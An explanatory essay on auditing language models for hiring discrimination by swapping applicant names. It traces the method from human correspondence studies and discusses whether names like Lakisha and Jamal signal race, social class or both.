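# Name-substitution audits of language models and what names signal besides race or gender

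## How a name-substitution audit works and where it comes from

A name-substitution audit tests whether a language model treats people differently because of their names. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can use that ability to answer questions about a document. The auditor gives the model the same document under different names and compares the decisions. The document is usually a résumé, because employers and recruiting platforms already use these models to screen applicants, but auditors have also used loan files and medical cases. Social scientists had long tested human employers this way, in what they call correspondence studies.

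Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) ran such an audit in *Can AI Judge You?*, using résumés written for the Indian labour market. One résumé was for a fictitious orthopaedic surgeon with every required qualification, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored it 72 out of 100 under both the name Rahul Damor and the name Rahul Tiwari. It scored an edited version of the résumé 30 under Damor and 70 under Tiwari. Damor is on the paper's list of surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that have special protection under the Indian constitution, and Tiwari is on its comparison list.

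Those scores alone don't show that the model discriminates by caste. Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant link between surname group and score across all the surnames they tried, and they picked out the striking pairs afterwards. Another model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, gave the higher score to the surname from the protected side, scoring a senior legal résumé at 78 for Sneha Yadav and 55 for Sneha Jha. The forty-point gap between the two Rahuls could still reflect caste, but it could also reflect something else about their surnames, or inconsistency, since a model can score the same file differently on different runs. Distinguishing between these explanations takes many names, many files and a careful design, and most of that design comes from experiments on people.

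### The field experiments

To observe hiring discrimination directly, researchers used to send pairs of actors to interview for the same jobs. Each pair in these older audit studies had one White actor and one Black or Hispanic actor, matched for traits such as height, dress and manner. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes several weaknesses of this method. Matched actors still differ from each other, and because they know the purpose of the study, they may unintentionally behave in ways that confirm it. Actors are also expensive, so the results depend on a small number of pairs. Fictitious written applications avoid these problems. British researchers had been sending them since around 1970, though some of their studies did not fully match the skills of minority and majority applicants.

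In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and moved Boston careers to Chicago and vice versa so that no real applicant would be recognisable. They then sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool, and typically sent two from each pool to an advertisement. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-associated name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a White-associated name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They measured callbacks, meaning phone calls or emails inviting the applicant to an interview.

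They sent 4,870 résumés, half under each kind of name. White-associated names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and Black-associated names 6.45 percent, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or 50 percent in relative terms. They estimated that a White-associated name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of work experience would. Moving from the weaker to the stronger pool of résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White-associated names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-associated ones.

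Most employers showed no difference because 83 percent of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. About 8.4 percent of employers favoured the White-associated names and 3.5 percent favoured the Black-associated ones. The 50 percent figure therefore describes the overall difference across the market, not how each employer behaved.

Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so they could attribute the gap in callbacks to the names and to nothing else on the page. They cautioned that, strictly, they had measured only the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds. Some employers may not notice a name, many Black Americans do not have a distinctive one, and a name might suggest social class as well as race. The experiment also measured only callbacks, the first stage of hiring, so it could not show who would have got the job or at what wage.

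Eighteen years later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) published a much larger version in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. The earlier experiment used whatever jobs the newspapers offered, but they chose 108 of the largest American companies and applied to each at up to 125 entry-level vacancies in different counties. They planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one Black-associated name and one White-associated name in each pair. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with White-associated names and 23.0 percent of those with Black-associated names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points again favours White-associated names, but it is only about 9 percent of the contact rate for Black-associated names.

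The callback gap shrank from 3.2 percentage points in the 2004 study to 2.1 in Kline and colleagues' study, a much more modest change than the fall in the relative gap from 50 percent to 9 percent. The later study's applicants heard back about three times as often overall, so a similar gap in points was a smaller fraction of the callback rate. At the 2004 callback rate for Black-associated names, a 2.1-point gap would have been a relative gap of about a third. A relative gap is therefore hard to interpret without the callback rate. Kline and colleagues also suggest that very large employers may discriminate less than others.

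Kline and colleagues applied to each company many times, so they could measure discrimination by individual employers, which the 2004 experiment could not do. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost by applicants with Black-associated names. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against those names, and expected no more than 5 percent of these identifications to be false. Opposing preferences can cancel out in an average, and they found no significant average gender gap even though some companies clearly favoured men and others women.

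### From employers to language models

When a model takes the employer's place in an audit, the prompt is all the text it receives, including the instructions, the job posting and the résumé. The model processes this text in tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. Post-training is the further training that developers give a model after its initial learning from text, to make it helpful and shape its conduct, often with people ranking its answers. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and near zero the model keeps to the most probable ones.

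Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, closely followed the field design. They took 6,007 real postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The names came from the lists used in the two American experiments. The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no on whether the candidate should get a phone screen. After dropping postings with missing fields, they had 24,024 pairs, which they tested on each of fourteen models.

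Audits of language models also keep the content identical across names, and can do so more strictly than Bertrand and Mullainathan could. Because they could not send one employer the same résumé twice, they sent each employer four different résumés and relied on random assignment over thousands of applications to make the résumés in the two name groups equal on average. An auditor can give a model the same file under every name, in separate requests. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) combined each of 12 hiring profiles with each of 40 full names, so that no group of names could end up with the weaker applicants.

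If an audit doesn't pair every name with every application, differences between the applications can look like effects of the names. Vohra and Ravikiran found this problem in their own data. In a side test of different wordings, they used only some of the combinations, and their schedule happened to tie names to applications. The applications under Black-associated names had a baseline rating of 2.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.39 for those under White-associated names. This looked like a penalty of about 0.4 points for Black-associated names, but it disappeared when they compared names on the same applications.

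Audits of language models can repeat a test in a way that audits of employers could not. An employer decides once, but an auditor can give a model the same file many times and measure how much the answer varies when nothing has changed. Roy and colleagues called each model 20 times per résumé in the main part of their study. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had models summarize the same résumé under eight names and ran every version twice, so they could compare the variation between names with the ordinary variation between runs. Repetition is still useful when the temperature is set to zero. Gao and colleagues treated each decision at that setting as deterministic, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that it does not guarantee the same answer every time, and two of the services they used added randomness that they could not switch off. Auditors cannot choose the temperature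 at all on some newer models. According to the programming site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

Sending more requests to one model makes the estimate for that model more precise, but the auditor learns nothing more about other models. The 1,300 advertisements in the 2004 study came from many separate employers, so their average is evidence about a labour market. Twenty-four thousand pairs put to one model are closer to a test of one of Kline and colleagues' companies than to their whole sample.

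An audit of a language model also involves no real vacancy. Bertrand and Mullainathan could send only as many résumés as there were new openings each week, a limit that model audits don't have. Model audits also lack a real employer with a position to fill and something to lose from a bad choice. A callback was already a rough proxy for a job, and a model's "yes" is one step further removed because a recruiter or another program would still have to act on it.

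Employers in the field experiments decided for themselves what to look for and how many people to call, but in a model audit the auditor writes the prompt. Models also vary widely in how often they say yes. Given the same files and the same prompt, Gao and colleagues' fourteen models advanced between 13 and 91 percent of candidates. The wording of the prompt may also affect the gap between groups. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites an earlier hiring audit in which the pattern of acceptances by race, ethnicity and gender changed with the prompt template.

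The prompt can also reveal that it is a test, whereas employers in 2001 had no reason to suspect an experiment. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the earlier requests and asked what each had been for. The models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time when it presented four applications that differed only in name, and never when it presented a single application.

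### The steps of an audit

In practice an auditor works through a sequence of decisions, and a mistake at an early one is difficult to repair later.

1. Decide what the comparison should isolate. Race and gender are the usual answers, but a name can also suggest a social class, an age or a country of origin, and a rare name may take up more tokens than a common one.
2. Choose the names. Each group needs several, so that the result does not hang on one Lakisha or one Emily, and the auditor has to check what the names signal and how else the lists differ.
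3. Prepare the files and pair them with names, either by giving every file every name or by random assignment. The files should leave the decision open, since an auditor learns little from a candidate whom the model would accept under any name.
4. Write the prompt and choose the form of the answer. The model can rate one candidate, say yes or no to one candidate, or rank several side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran argue that a defensible audit needs more than one of these formats.
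5. Build in checks on the test itself. In a placebo comparison the trait under study does not differ, so any gap that appears is a product of the method. A planted disparity is a difference of known size that the auditor puts into the data, to find out whether the audit would detect a real one.
6. Run the requests, with repetitions, and calculate the gap together with its uncertainty. Finding no significant gap is a weaker result than showing that any gap must be smaller than some margin fixed in advance.
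7. Work out what could have produced the result, and how far it extends to other models, other prompts and decisions that the audit did not include.

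## What changing a name can and cannot isolate

Suppose a model scores a résumé 72 under the name Emily Walsh and 67 under the name Lakisha Washington. Write Y(file, name) for the model's decision on a file under a given name. The effect of the name on this file is then

Y(file, Emily Walsh) − Y(file, Lakisha Washington) = 5 points.

An auditor can give a language model the same file under two different names and observe both outputs, which statisticians call potential outcomes. A field experimenter cannot observe both. Averaging the difference between the outputs over many files and over all the names on two lists gives the gap between the lists.

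The gap in outcomes is the effect of using one list of names instead of another. A result for Lakisha is always relative to some other name, and a different comparison name could change it. To call the gap an effect of race, the auditor has to assume that the race the names signal is the only difference between the lists that matters to the decision.

### Excludability and information equivalence

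Excludability is the assumption that a name affects the decision only through perceived race. The term comes from instrumental-variable analysis, which researchers use when they can't set a cause directly but can vary something else that affects it. In an audit, the auditor can set the name but not the race that the model associates with it.

"Information equivalence", a term from survey research, means that each reader would form the same beliefs about all of a scenario's background features whichever version they read (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018, *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*). Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because a reader can still draw several conclusions from one name.

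Dafoe and colleagues showed how easily the condition fails. They told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and randomly described it as a democracy or not. They then asked about ten other features of the country ten years earlier, such as its wealth, main religion, oil reserves and alliances. These questions were placebo comparisons, because the experimenters wanted the description to change only beliefs about the form of government. In the basic version of the scenario, the two groups' answers differed on all ten. Respondents who read that the country was a democracy thought it more likely to have been rich, mostly Christian and an American ally.

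The researchers explain this with what they call a realistic Bayesian reader, who learns one fact and then revises their beliefs about everything associated with it in the real world. A language model probably does something similar, because it learned from text in which names, occupations, birth years and neighbourhoods occur together.

Adding detail to the file only partly helps. In another of their experiments, Dafoe and colleagues described a welfare applicant with a name such as Emily or Latoya. When the description also rated the applicant as a worker, respondents' beliefs about the applicant's work experience and criminal record differed less between the names. Their beliefs about the applicant's childhood class background and chances of having another child still differed. Detail can even make the problem worse. For example, placing the imaginary country in the Middle East would strengthen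 the inference from democracy to religion, because the two are more closely related there than worldwide.

Information equivalence and excludability are nearly the same assumption when people read the names, but they can differ for language models. A name that takes up more tokens might shift a model's output even if the model associates exactly the same things with the person who has it. Information equivalence would then hold but excludability would fail, and an auditor who only asked the model what it associates with each name would miss the problem.

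### Splitting the gap into parts

If the traits that a name carries act separately, the gap is a sum:

gap = race + class + age + origin + rarity.

How much a trait contributes to the gap depends on how much the two lists of names differ in it and how strongly it affects the model's decision. If the names on one list suggest people ten years younger, and the model subtracts a tenth of a point for each year younger, age contributes one point. A trait contributes nothing if the lists don't differ in it or if it doesn't affect the decision. Contributions can also cancel out. A model that subtracted two points for a Black-associated name and added two for a rare one could show no gap if the Black-associated names were also rare.

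The auditor observes only the total gap, so the natural way to find the part due to class is to measure the gap twice. Suppose an invented hiring model approves 50 percent of files under ordinary White-associated names and 47 percent under ordinary Black-associated ones, a gap of 3 points. The auditor then repeats the test with new lists of names that all suggest the same social class, and the gap falls to 1 point. Class appears to explain 2 of the 3 points, and race the other one.

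That is correct if the parts add up and the new lists differ from the old ones only in class. The table gives the percentage of yes answers for two invented models, and the subtraction works for only one of them.

| Names | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| White-associated, middle-class | 50 | 50 |
| Black-associated, middle-class | 49 | 49 |
| White-associated, working-class | 48 | 50 |
| Black-associated, working-class | 47 | 47 |

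Suppose that Models A and B both show a 3-point gap on the ordinary lists, which compare middle-class White-associated names with working-class Black-associated ones, and a 1-point gap when all the names are middle-class. In Model A, a working-class name lowers the score by 2 points for either group, so subtracting the second gap from the first correctly measures the effect of class. In Model B, a working-class name lowers the score by 2 points only if it is also Black-associated. If the auditor had matched the lists on working-class names instead, Model B's gap would have stayed at 3 points, and class would have seemed to explain none of it. Because 2 of those points arise only when both traits are present, there is no correct way to divide them between race and class. An auditor who tested only middle-class names couldn't tell the two models apart.

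The subtraction also fails if the class-matched names are weaker signals of race. Suppose class has no influence, and the model's yes rate falls by 4 points whenever it infers that a candidate is Black. If it infers this three-quarters of the time for the ordinary Black-associated names and never for the White-associated names, the gap is 3 points. If it infers this only a quarter of the time for the class-matched names, the gap is 1 point. The auditor would then wrongly attribute 2 points to class. This could easily happen in practice, since the names that an auditor drops for sounding poor may also be the most racially distinctive.

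Dafoe and colleagues recommend measuring the belief an experiment is meant to change, which would expose this error. Dividing each gap by the difference in how often the two lists are perceived as Black gives 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 and 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, so the apparent effect of class disappears. But the division is valid only under excludability. If class did affect the decision, the figure for the ordinary lists would combine the effects of class and race.

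The new names may also be older or more common than the ones they replaced, in which case some of the missing 2 points are due to differences in age or rarity.

An auditor can keep the same names and vary what else the file reveals. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving or withholding information about a mediating variable, which is one through which the treatment may act. An audit could, for example, add a line about family background to some of the files. The gap in the files with that line estimates a controlled direct effect, the effect of the names when class is fixed at a stated level. Because the names stay the same, a fall in the gap is less likely to come from a weaker signal of race. For Model B, the answer would still depend on which class the line described, so the auditor would need to try more than one. The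 line would also have to change perceived class and nothing else, which is much the same assumption that was made earlier about the names.

### Is class a confound or a part of race?

These calculations all treat race and class as separate quantities, but scholars disagree about whether they are. The view that they are separate is more familiar in economics, where James Heckman defined discrimination as the effect of varying race while keeping everything else constant. On that view, class is a confound. A model that marks down every working-class name has a different fault from one that marks down Black candidates, and an audit that can't distinguish the two may report the wrong fault.

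In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) report surveys in which Americans inferred class from such names. They present the case for removing this class signal and the case against it, without choosing between them. Researchers who regard the signal as a "bug" should look for names from each group that suggest the same class. But this method assumes that perceived race does not itself cause perceived class. If a reader thinks a candidate is poor because she seems to be Black, that inference is one of the ways race affects the decision, and matching the names on class removes it from the result.

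The rival position grew out of a problem with treating race as a cause. Statisticians usually define a cause as something an experiment could in principle assign, and nobody can assign a person's race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceptions of race instead, which an experimenter can change. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that race consists of many elements, including skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status, and that researchers can study the effect of exposure to a racial cue or of varying one element within a group. If socioeconomic status is part of race, an audit that equalises it measures only the effect of the remaining elements.

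Historical evidence supports treating class as one of the elements of race. *The Social and Statistical Construction of Race* links Freedman's Bank records, which noted depositors' skin tone, to the 1870 US census. Among people with light brown skin, those who were wealthier or could read were more likely to appear in the census as White or Mulatto. Class therefore helped determine which race an official wrote down, so a historian who compared the races while holding class constant would be adjusting for one of the factors used to classify people by race.

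In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) goes further than Sen and Wasow and denies that an audit could isolate race even in principle. Suppose two résumés list a high school diploma, one under a Black-associated name and the other under a White-associated name. Because American schools are segregated and unequally funded, an employer may assume that the diplomas come from schools of different quality. Naming the same school on both doesn't solve this, because attending a mostly White school suggests something different about a Black student than about a White one. Identical credentials can therefore have different meanings because of what race is in that society.

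Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply the argument to statistical controls. They imagine a prosecutor reading the files of a Black person and a White person, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The shared location makes the two alike in one way but different in another, because the prosecutor would expect to find the Black person there and not the White one. If beliefs about neighbourhood or class are part of perceiving race, they are what statisticians call bad controls, and adjusting for them removes part of the effect under study. Choosing which features to equalise is then a judgement about which people deserve equal treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to defend it openly as such.

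Kohler-Hausmann still thinks an audit can reveal discrimination, because most people agree that candidates with the same listed credentials ought to get the same response, whatever their race. That agreement comes from a view about fairness and doesn't depend on the experimenter making two people identical.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) defends the counterfactual test with an analogy to art sales. Buyers pay more for an original painting than for a near-perfect forgery, and the value they put on authenticity is a social convention. An experimenter can't turn a forgery into an original, but can list an original as a forgery and see how much offers fall. Similarly, swapping a name changes a signal of race without changing race itself. Weinberger therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat the name as part of the bundle of traits that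 makes up race. On this view, the name is a proxy for race, which is why experimenters choose names by how reliably they indicate it.

This is a good answer to the claim that a socially constructed category can't be tested by experiment. It doesn't settle how to treat class, because Weinberger's test also requires a convincing argument for excludability, which here means that the names differ in what they convey about race and not about other features. The objection doesn't refute Kohler-Hausmann's point that statistics alone cannot decide what to hold constant.

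The choice between ordinary and class-matched name lists depends on what the auditor needs to find out. A company considering a screening model needs to know whether applicants with Black-associated names will fare worse. Those applicants' names will also carry class signals, so the 3-point gap from ordinary lists is the relevant figure, provided the lists resemble the names of real applicants. Even a penalty for names with many tokens counts here, although token length is not part of race. If the class-matched gap were zero, the company's applicants could still face the full 3-point gap.

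Class-matched names suit the narrower question of whether the model treats candidates differently by race when their names suggest the same class. The answer bears on whether the model responds to race itself, but only at the class level those names suggest. A developer trying to repair the model needs more information than either gap provides. Crabtree and colleagues suggest designs that include every combination of race and class, as in the table above. With all four figures, the developer of Model A would learn that correcting only for race would leave a 2-point class penalty in place regardless of race. The developer of Model B would learn that the penalty falls only on working-class Black-associated names.

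## Race or social class: the dispute over names in field experiments

People usually cite the 2004 callback gap, which favoured names like Emily and Greg over names like Lakisha and Jamal, as evidence of racial discrimination. But employers who cared only about social class could have produced the same gap if they assumed that applicants with names like Lakisha came from poorer families. The same doubt applies to audits of language models that reuse these names, such as Gao, Jiang and Yan's. Researchers have collected much more evidence that Black-associated names sound poorer than that employers act on this impression.

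### Callbacks and mothers' education

Bertrand and Mullainathan anticipated the objection that employers were responding to social class rather than race, and tried to answer it with their own data. They used Massachusetts birth records from 1970 to 1986 to calculate, for each name, the share of mothers who had at least finished high school, and compared this with the name's callback rate. If employers were avoiding names that sounded poor, names chosen by better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks than other names in the same racial group.

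Names given by better-educated mothers tended to get fewer callbacks, and the rank correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups of names. Of the mothers who named a Black daughter Aisha, 77 percent had finished high school, but applicants named Aisha got callbacks 2.2 percent of the time. For Latoya, the figures were 56 percent and 8.4 percent. Mothers of boys named Jamal were much better educated than mothers of boys named Leroy, but applicants named Jamal got fewer callbacks.

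| Names | Mothers who finished high school: names in the experiment | Mothers who finished high school: all births in the group | Rank correlation with callbacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White women | 91.7% | 83.9% | −0.32 |
| Black women | 61.0% | 70.2% | −0.38 |
| White men | 91.7% | 83.5% | −0.03 |
| Black men | 66.7% | 68.9% | −0.60 |

This is weak evidence, because each correlation rests on only eight or nine names. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect of class. Each woman's name also appeared on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70, so luck may account for much of the difference between names. Still, none of the four separate groups showed a significant correlation.

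The same table also partly supports the critics. Among all girls born in the state, the share of mothers who had finished high school was about 14 percentage points higher for White girls than for Black girls. Among girls with the names used in the experiment, the gap was 31 points. For boys, it grew from 15 points to 25. By picking racially distinctive names, Bertrand and Mullainathan roughly doubled the class difference between the groups.

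Their other main argument used addresses, which they had also assigned at random. Applicants from neighbourhoods with more college graduates got more callbacks, so employers responded to signs of social standing. If Black-associated names worked mainly by suggesting a poor background, Bertrand and Mullainathan reasoned, a good address should have corrected that impression and narrowed the callback gap, but it didn't.

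That reasoning holds only if a good address cancels what the name suggests. If employers instead mark applicants down separately for a poor-sounding name and a poor address, a better address helps everyone equally, and the gap between the names stays the same even if class is its only cause. The estimate was also imprecise, with a standard error nearly as large as the whole benefit that applicants with White-associated names got from living among more graduates.

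### Who has distinctively Black names

Mothers' education describes the people who have a name, and several researchers have studied those people directly. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, used Californian birth records to find out who has such names and how their lives turn out. They scored each name by how common it is among Black people compared with White people:

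index = P(name | Black) ÷ [P(name | Black) + P(name | White)].

Scores range from 0, for a name that only White people have, to 1, for a name that only Black people have. A name twice as common among Black people as among White people scores 0.67.

Among Black people born in the two decades before the study, a high score was a strong sign of a poorer background, which it had not been for earlier generations. But the name itself didn't seem to add to the disadvantage. Once Fryer and Levitt accounted for the circumstances of their birth, women with distinctively Black names had about as much schooling as Black women with other names, and had their first child at about the same age.

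This is puzzling if such a name reduces an applicant's callbacks by a third, since a loss that large should visibly harm a career. Fryer and Levitt suggested how both findings could be true. Employers who discriminate by race may reject some Black applicants early because of their names, and the others later, on learning their race. A distinctive name would then lose an applicant callbacks but few jobs. Employers might instead be reacting to something else the name suggests about a person's background. Fryer and Levitt couldn't test one explanation against the other, because their data had no good measure of people's productivity and didn't include everything that would be on their résumés.

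Kreisman and Smith (2023), in *Distinctively Black Names and Educational Outcomes*, applied the same index to 3.3 million Black students who had taken the PSAT, a practice American college entrance exam. Students with the most distinctively Black names scored nearly 0.6 standard deviations lower than Black students with the least distinctive ones. The difference was about 0.2 among students from the same ZIP code whose parents had similar incomes and education. Fryer and Levitt had found no such difference in schooling, even before adjusting for background, perhaps because their data covered only women who had children young, few of whom had gone far in school.

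Kreisman and Smith then compared siblings, using about 720,000 Black students with a brother or sister in the data. Within these families, a more distinctive name made practically no difference to test scores and none to college enrolment or graduation. The names of a student's siblings predicted the student's score about as well as the student's own name did, which suggests that the name is a sign of the household and has little effect of its own. Kreisman and Smith caution against extending this result to hiring. Teachers know their students and don't need to guess anything from a name, whereas an employer with a résumé has little else to go on.

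An employer who took a distinctively Black name as a sign of a less advantaged childhood would therefore be right on average. Seeing an applicant's education on a résumé wouldn't remove the association. When Kreisman and Smith pooled Black and White students and adjusted for high school, college and major, test scores still fell by 0.56 standard deviations from one end of the index to the other. These findings make the class explanation possible, but they don't show what employers believe. Kreisman and Smith doubt that employers know the correlation well enough to use it.

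### A later experiment without the gap

The class explanation gained support from an experiment that David Deming and colleagues had designed to measure the value of degrees from for-profit colleges. They sent out 10,484 résumés and also varied the applicants' names, so Simonsohn (2016), in *Greg vs. Jamal*, could use their data to test for a racial gap. The overall callback rate was 8.2 percent, about the same as in the 2004 experiment, but the rate for White-associated names was 0.4 percentage points lower than for the others, with a confidence interval from 1.3 points lower to 0.5 points higher.

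A null result can simply mean that a study was too small, so Simonsohn checked whether the new data were consistent with an effect large enough for the 2004 experiment to detect. They were not, because even if the true gap had been 0.5 points, the top of the interval, an experiment of the original size would have had only a 9 percent chance of detecting it.

Simonsohn suspected that the two studies got different results because they used different names. Bertrand and Mullainathan had used Rasheed, Leroy and Jamal, while Deming and colleagues had used Malik, Darius and Andre. He asked 202 online respondents to compare a Black-associated name from one list with one from the other, and they perceived people with the Bertrand and Mullainathan names as poorer. In a second survey, 201 respondents perceived the Deming names as somewhat less Black than the Bertrand and Mullainathan names, but still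 as Black far more often than a set of control names.

If a weaker racial signal had led employers to recognise a third fewer of these applicants as Black, a 3.2-point gap would have fallen only to about 2.1 points, well outside Simonsohn's interval. So something else must have differed between the experiments, and social class is a reasonable candidate.

That is not the only possible explanation, and Simonsohn called his conclusion tentative. A software fault had left Deming and colleagues unable to tell their Black applicants from their Hispanic ones, so he could compare White-associated names only with a mixture of the two. An advantage for Hispanic-associated names could have hidden a penalty for Black-associated ones. If the mixture was half and half and the Black-associated names suffered the full 2004 penalty, the Hispanic-associated names must have done better than the White-associated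 ones by about 4 points. That would be surprising, since the older audits with actors tended to find minority applicants at a disadvantage. But a smaller advantage could have hidden a smaller penalty, so the fault leaves some room for doubt.

The results also varied by type of job. For jobs that didn't require a degree, like those in the 2004 experiment, White men were 4 points less likely to get a callback. For jobs that did, the estimated callback rate was again lower for White-associated names, but the interval included a 2.5-point advantage for them, so that result is inconclusive.

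Simonsohn left White-associated names out of his survey because he thought respondents would be reluctant to admit that those names sounded higher in status. The survey therefore shows that Jamal sounds poorer than Malik, but not how either name compares with Greg.

At least three other experiments had reproduced the 2004 result. Simonsohn thought their Black-associated names, which included Latoya, Tanisha and DeShawn, also sounded low in status, although he didn't test this. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis 2017) reviewed 89 correspondence studies and found that 37.5 percent had taken their names from the 2004 experiment or from a popular list published the following year. Repeating an experiment with the same kind of names makes its result more certain but doesn't help separate the effects of race and class.

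### What people infer from the names

Gaddis wanted to know whether all Black-associated names convey race equally well. In New York State's birth records, he found pairs of names that matched on race but differed in class. About 92 percent of boys named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92 percent of boys named Jabari, but only 13 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57 percent of the Jabaris' mothers. He then asked 7,881 online respondents which race or ethnicity, if any, they associated with each name in a set.

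Respondents identified Black-associated names as Black 91.8 percent of the time when the names were those given by the least-educated mothers, but only 59.5 percent of the time when they were those given by the most-educated mothers. A large difference remained after Gaddis adjusted for the share of mothers choosing each name who were Black. People seem to use class as a clue to race, and to be less likely to recognise a name as Black if it comes from educated families.

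An auditor who switches to higher-status names is therefore likely to weaken the signal of race too. Gaddis points to an extreme case, an experiment in which Rajeev Darolia and colleagues gave Black applicants ordinary first names paired with surnames common among Black Americans, such as Washington. They found no discrimination, but employers may not have noticed the signal. In Gaddis's survey, respondents still identified White-associated first names as White about two-thirds of the time when those names appeared with such surnames.

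After Gaddis measured what people infer about race from names, Crabtree and colleagues measured what they infer about class. Their five surveys collected 151,899 judgements from 11,530 respondents on 1,000 combinations of first name and surname. Respondents expected people with White- and Asian-associated names to have the most education and income, followed by people with Black-associated names and then Hispanic-associated names. In the fourth survey, which asked only about class, the White- and Black-associated names hardly overlapped in perceived class. Respondents placed a few Black-associated names above the middle class and a few White-associated names below it, so an auditor who wants to match names on class would have to choose from these exceptions.

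The fifth survey tested whether stating a person's education, as résumés usually do, removes the class signal from their name. Its 1,858 respondents were told that a named person had a high school diploma, a degree from a public state university or a degree from a private Ivy League university. When told of a diploma or a state university degree, respondents still placed people with Black-associated names in a lower class than people with White-associated names. The Ivy League degree narrowed the difference considerably but didn't remove it. A typical audit résumé lists a diploma or an ordinary degree, so it would leave much of the class signal in place.

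Three of these surveys asked about race before income and education, which could have encouraged respondents to think in racial terms. The fourth survey produced a similar pattern without the race question, so the order probably didn't matter much. A bigger limitation is that all five surveys asked people to think about what a name suggests. An employer skimming résumés may never form an opinion about an applicant's class, or may form one and ignore it.

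### Whether the inference affects the decision

Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, studied behaviour rather than impressions by reanalysing an experiment in which American state legislators' offices received requests for information from fictitious White, Black and Latino constituents. The experiment had used many names, and public records contained detailed information about people with those names, so Butler and Homola could test whether officials were reacting to anything besides race. They concluded that the officials were responding mainly to race, as the excludability assumption requires.

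This answers the critics for that setting, but it doesn't carry over easily to hiring. An employer has good reason to wonder how well educated an applicant is, while an office answering a constituent's question has little reason to wonder about the constituent's education.

Abel and Burger (2023), in *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination*, tested a decision closer to hiring and made use of people's disagreement about which race a name suggests. Their participants were about equally likely to think of a Darryl as Black or as White. If two people see the same name and only one of them thinks it belongs to a Black person, class associations that everyone has with the name can't explain a difference between their decisions.

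Abel and Burger recruited 1,500 Americans, more than half of whom had hiring experience. They used the first names of 30 real workers who had transcribed financial receipts. Participants estimated how many out of ten people with a given name were Black, White or another race, and also guessed their education, age, character and accuracy at the task. They then chose between pairs of workers, knowing only their names, and earned ten cents each time they picked the more accurate one.

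Participants were 29.6 points less likely to hire a worker they were certain was Black than one they were certain was White. Adjusting for the years of education they attributed to each worker reduced this gap to 24.6 points. Among participants judging the same pair of names, the gap was still 15.8 points. Excluding every pair with a distinctively Black name, such as Shanice or Tyrone, hardly changed the overall figure.

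The fall from 29.6 to 24.6 points is the closest thing in these studies to a direct estimate of how much class matters. It is small, but it probably understates the role of class, because education is only one part of class. Unlike real recruiters, participants saw no résumés and usually decided in about two seconds, so the size of the gap isn't comparable with the 3.2 points in the 2004 study.

The 15.8-point gap is good evidence that the shared class associations of particular names aren't the only factor. It doesn't prove that race is the cause, because Abel and Burger didn't assign perceived race at random. A participant who thinks of Darryl as Black may differ in other ways from one who thinks of him as White, or may have a particular Darryl in mind who was both Black and poor.

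Abel and Burger's figures on education bear on whether class is a confound or part of how people perceive race. Across all the names, participants attributed 0.73 fewer years of education to people they thought were Black. Among participants judging the same name, the difference was still 0.61 years, so the impression of less education depended mostly on the race a participant had in mind and only a little on the name itself. For age, participants thought people they took to be Black were 6.5 years younger across all the names, but only 1.4 years younger when the name was the same, so most of that impression came from the particular names.

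These figures suggest that people do infer class from race, which strengthens the case against matching names on class. Gaddis's results suggest that they also infer race from class. Both could easily be true, which would explain why it has been so difficult to find names that vary in one but not the other.

### What the evidence on people supports

The usual Black-associated names suggest lower social class to Americans, even when the person's degree is stated. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, the two lists of names also differed more in class than Black and White families in Massachusetts did. Their defence doesn't rule out that class contributed to the gap they found, so it would be wrong to describe that gap as the effect of race with everything else held equal.

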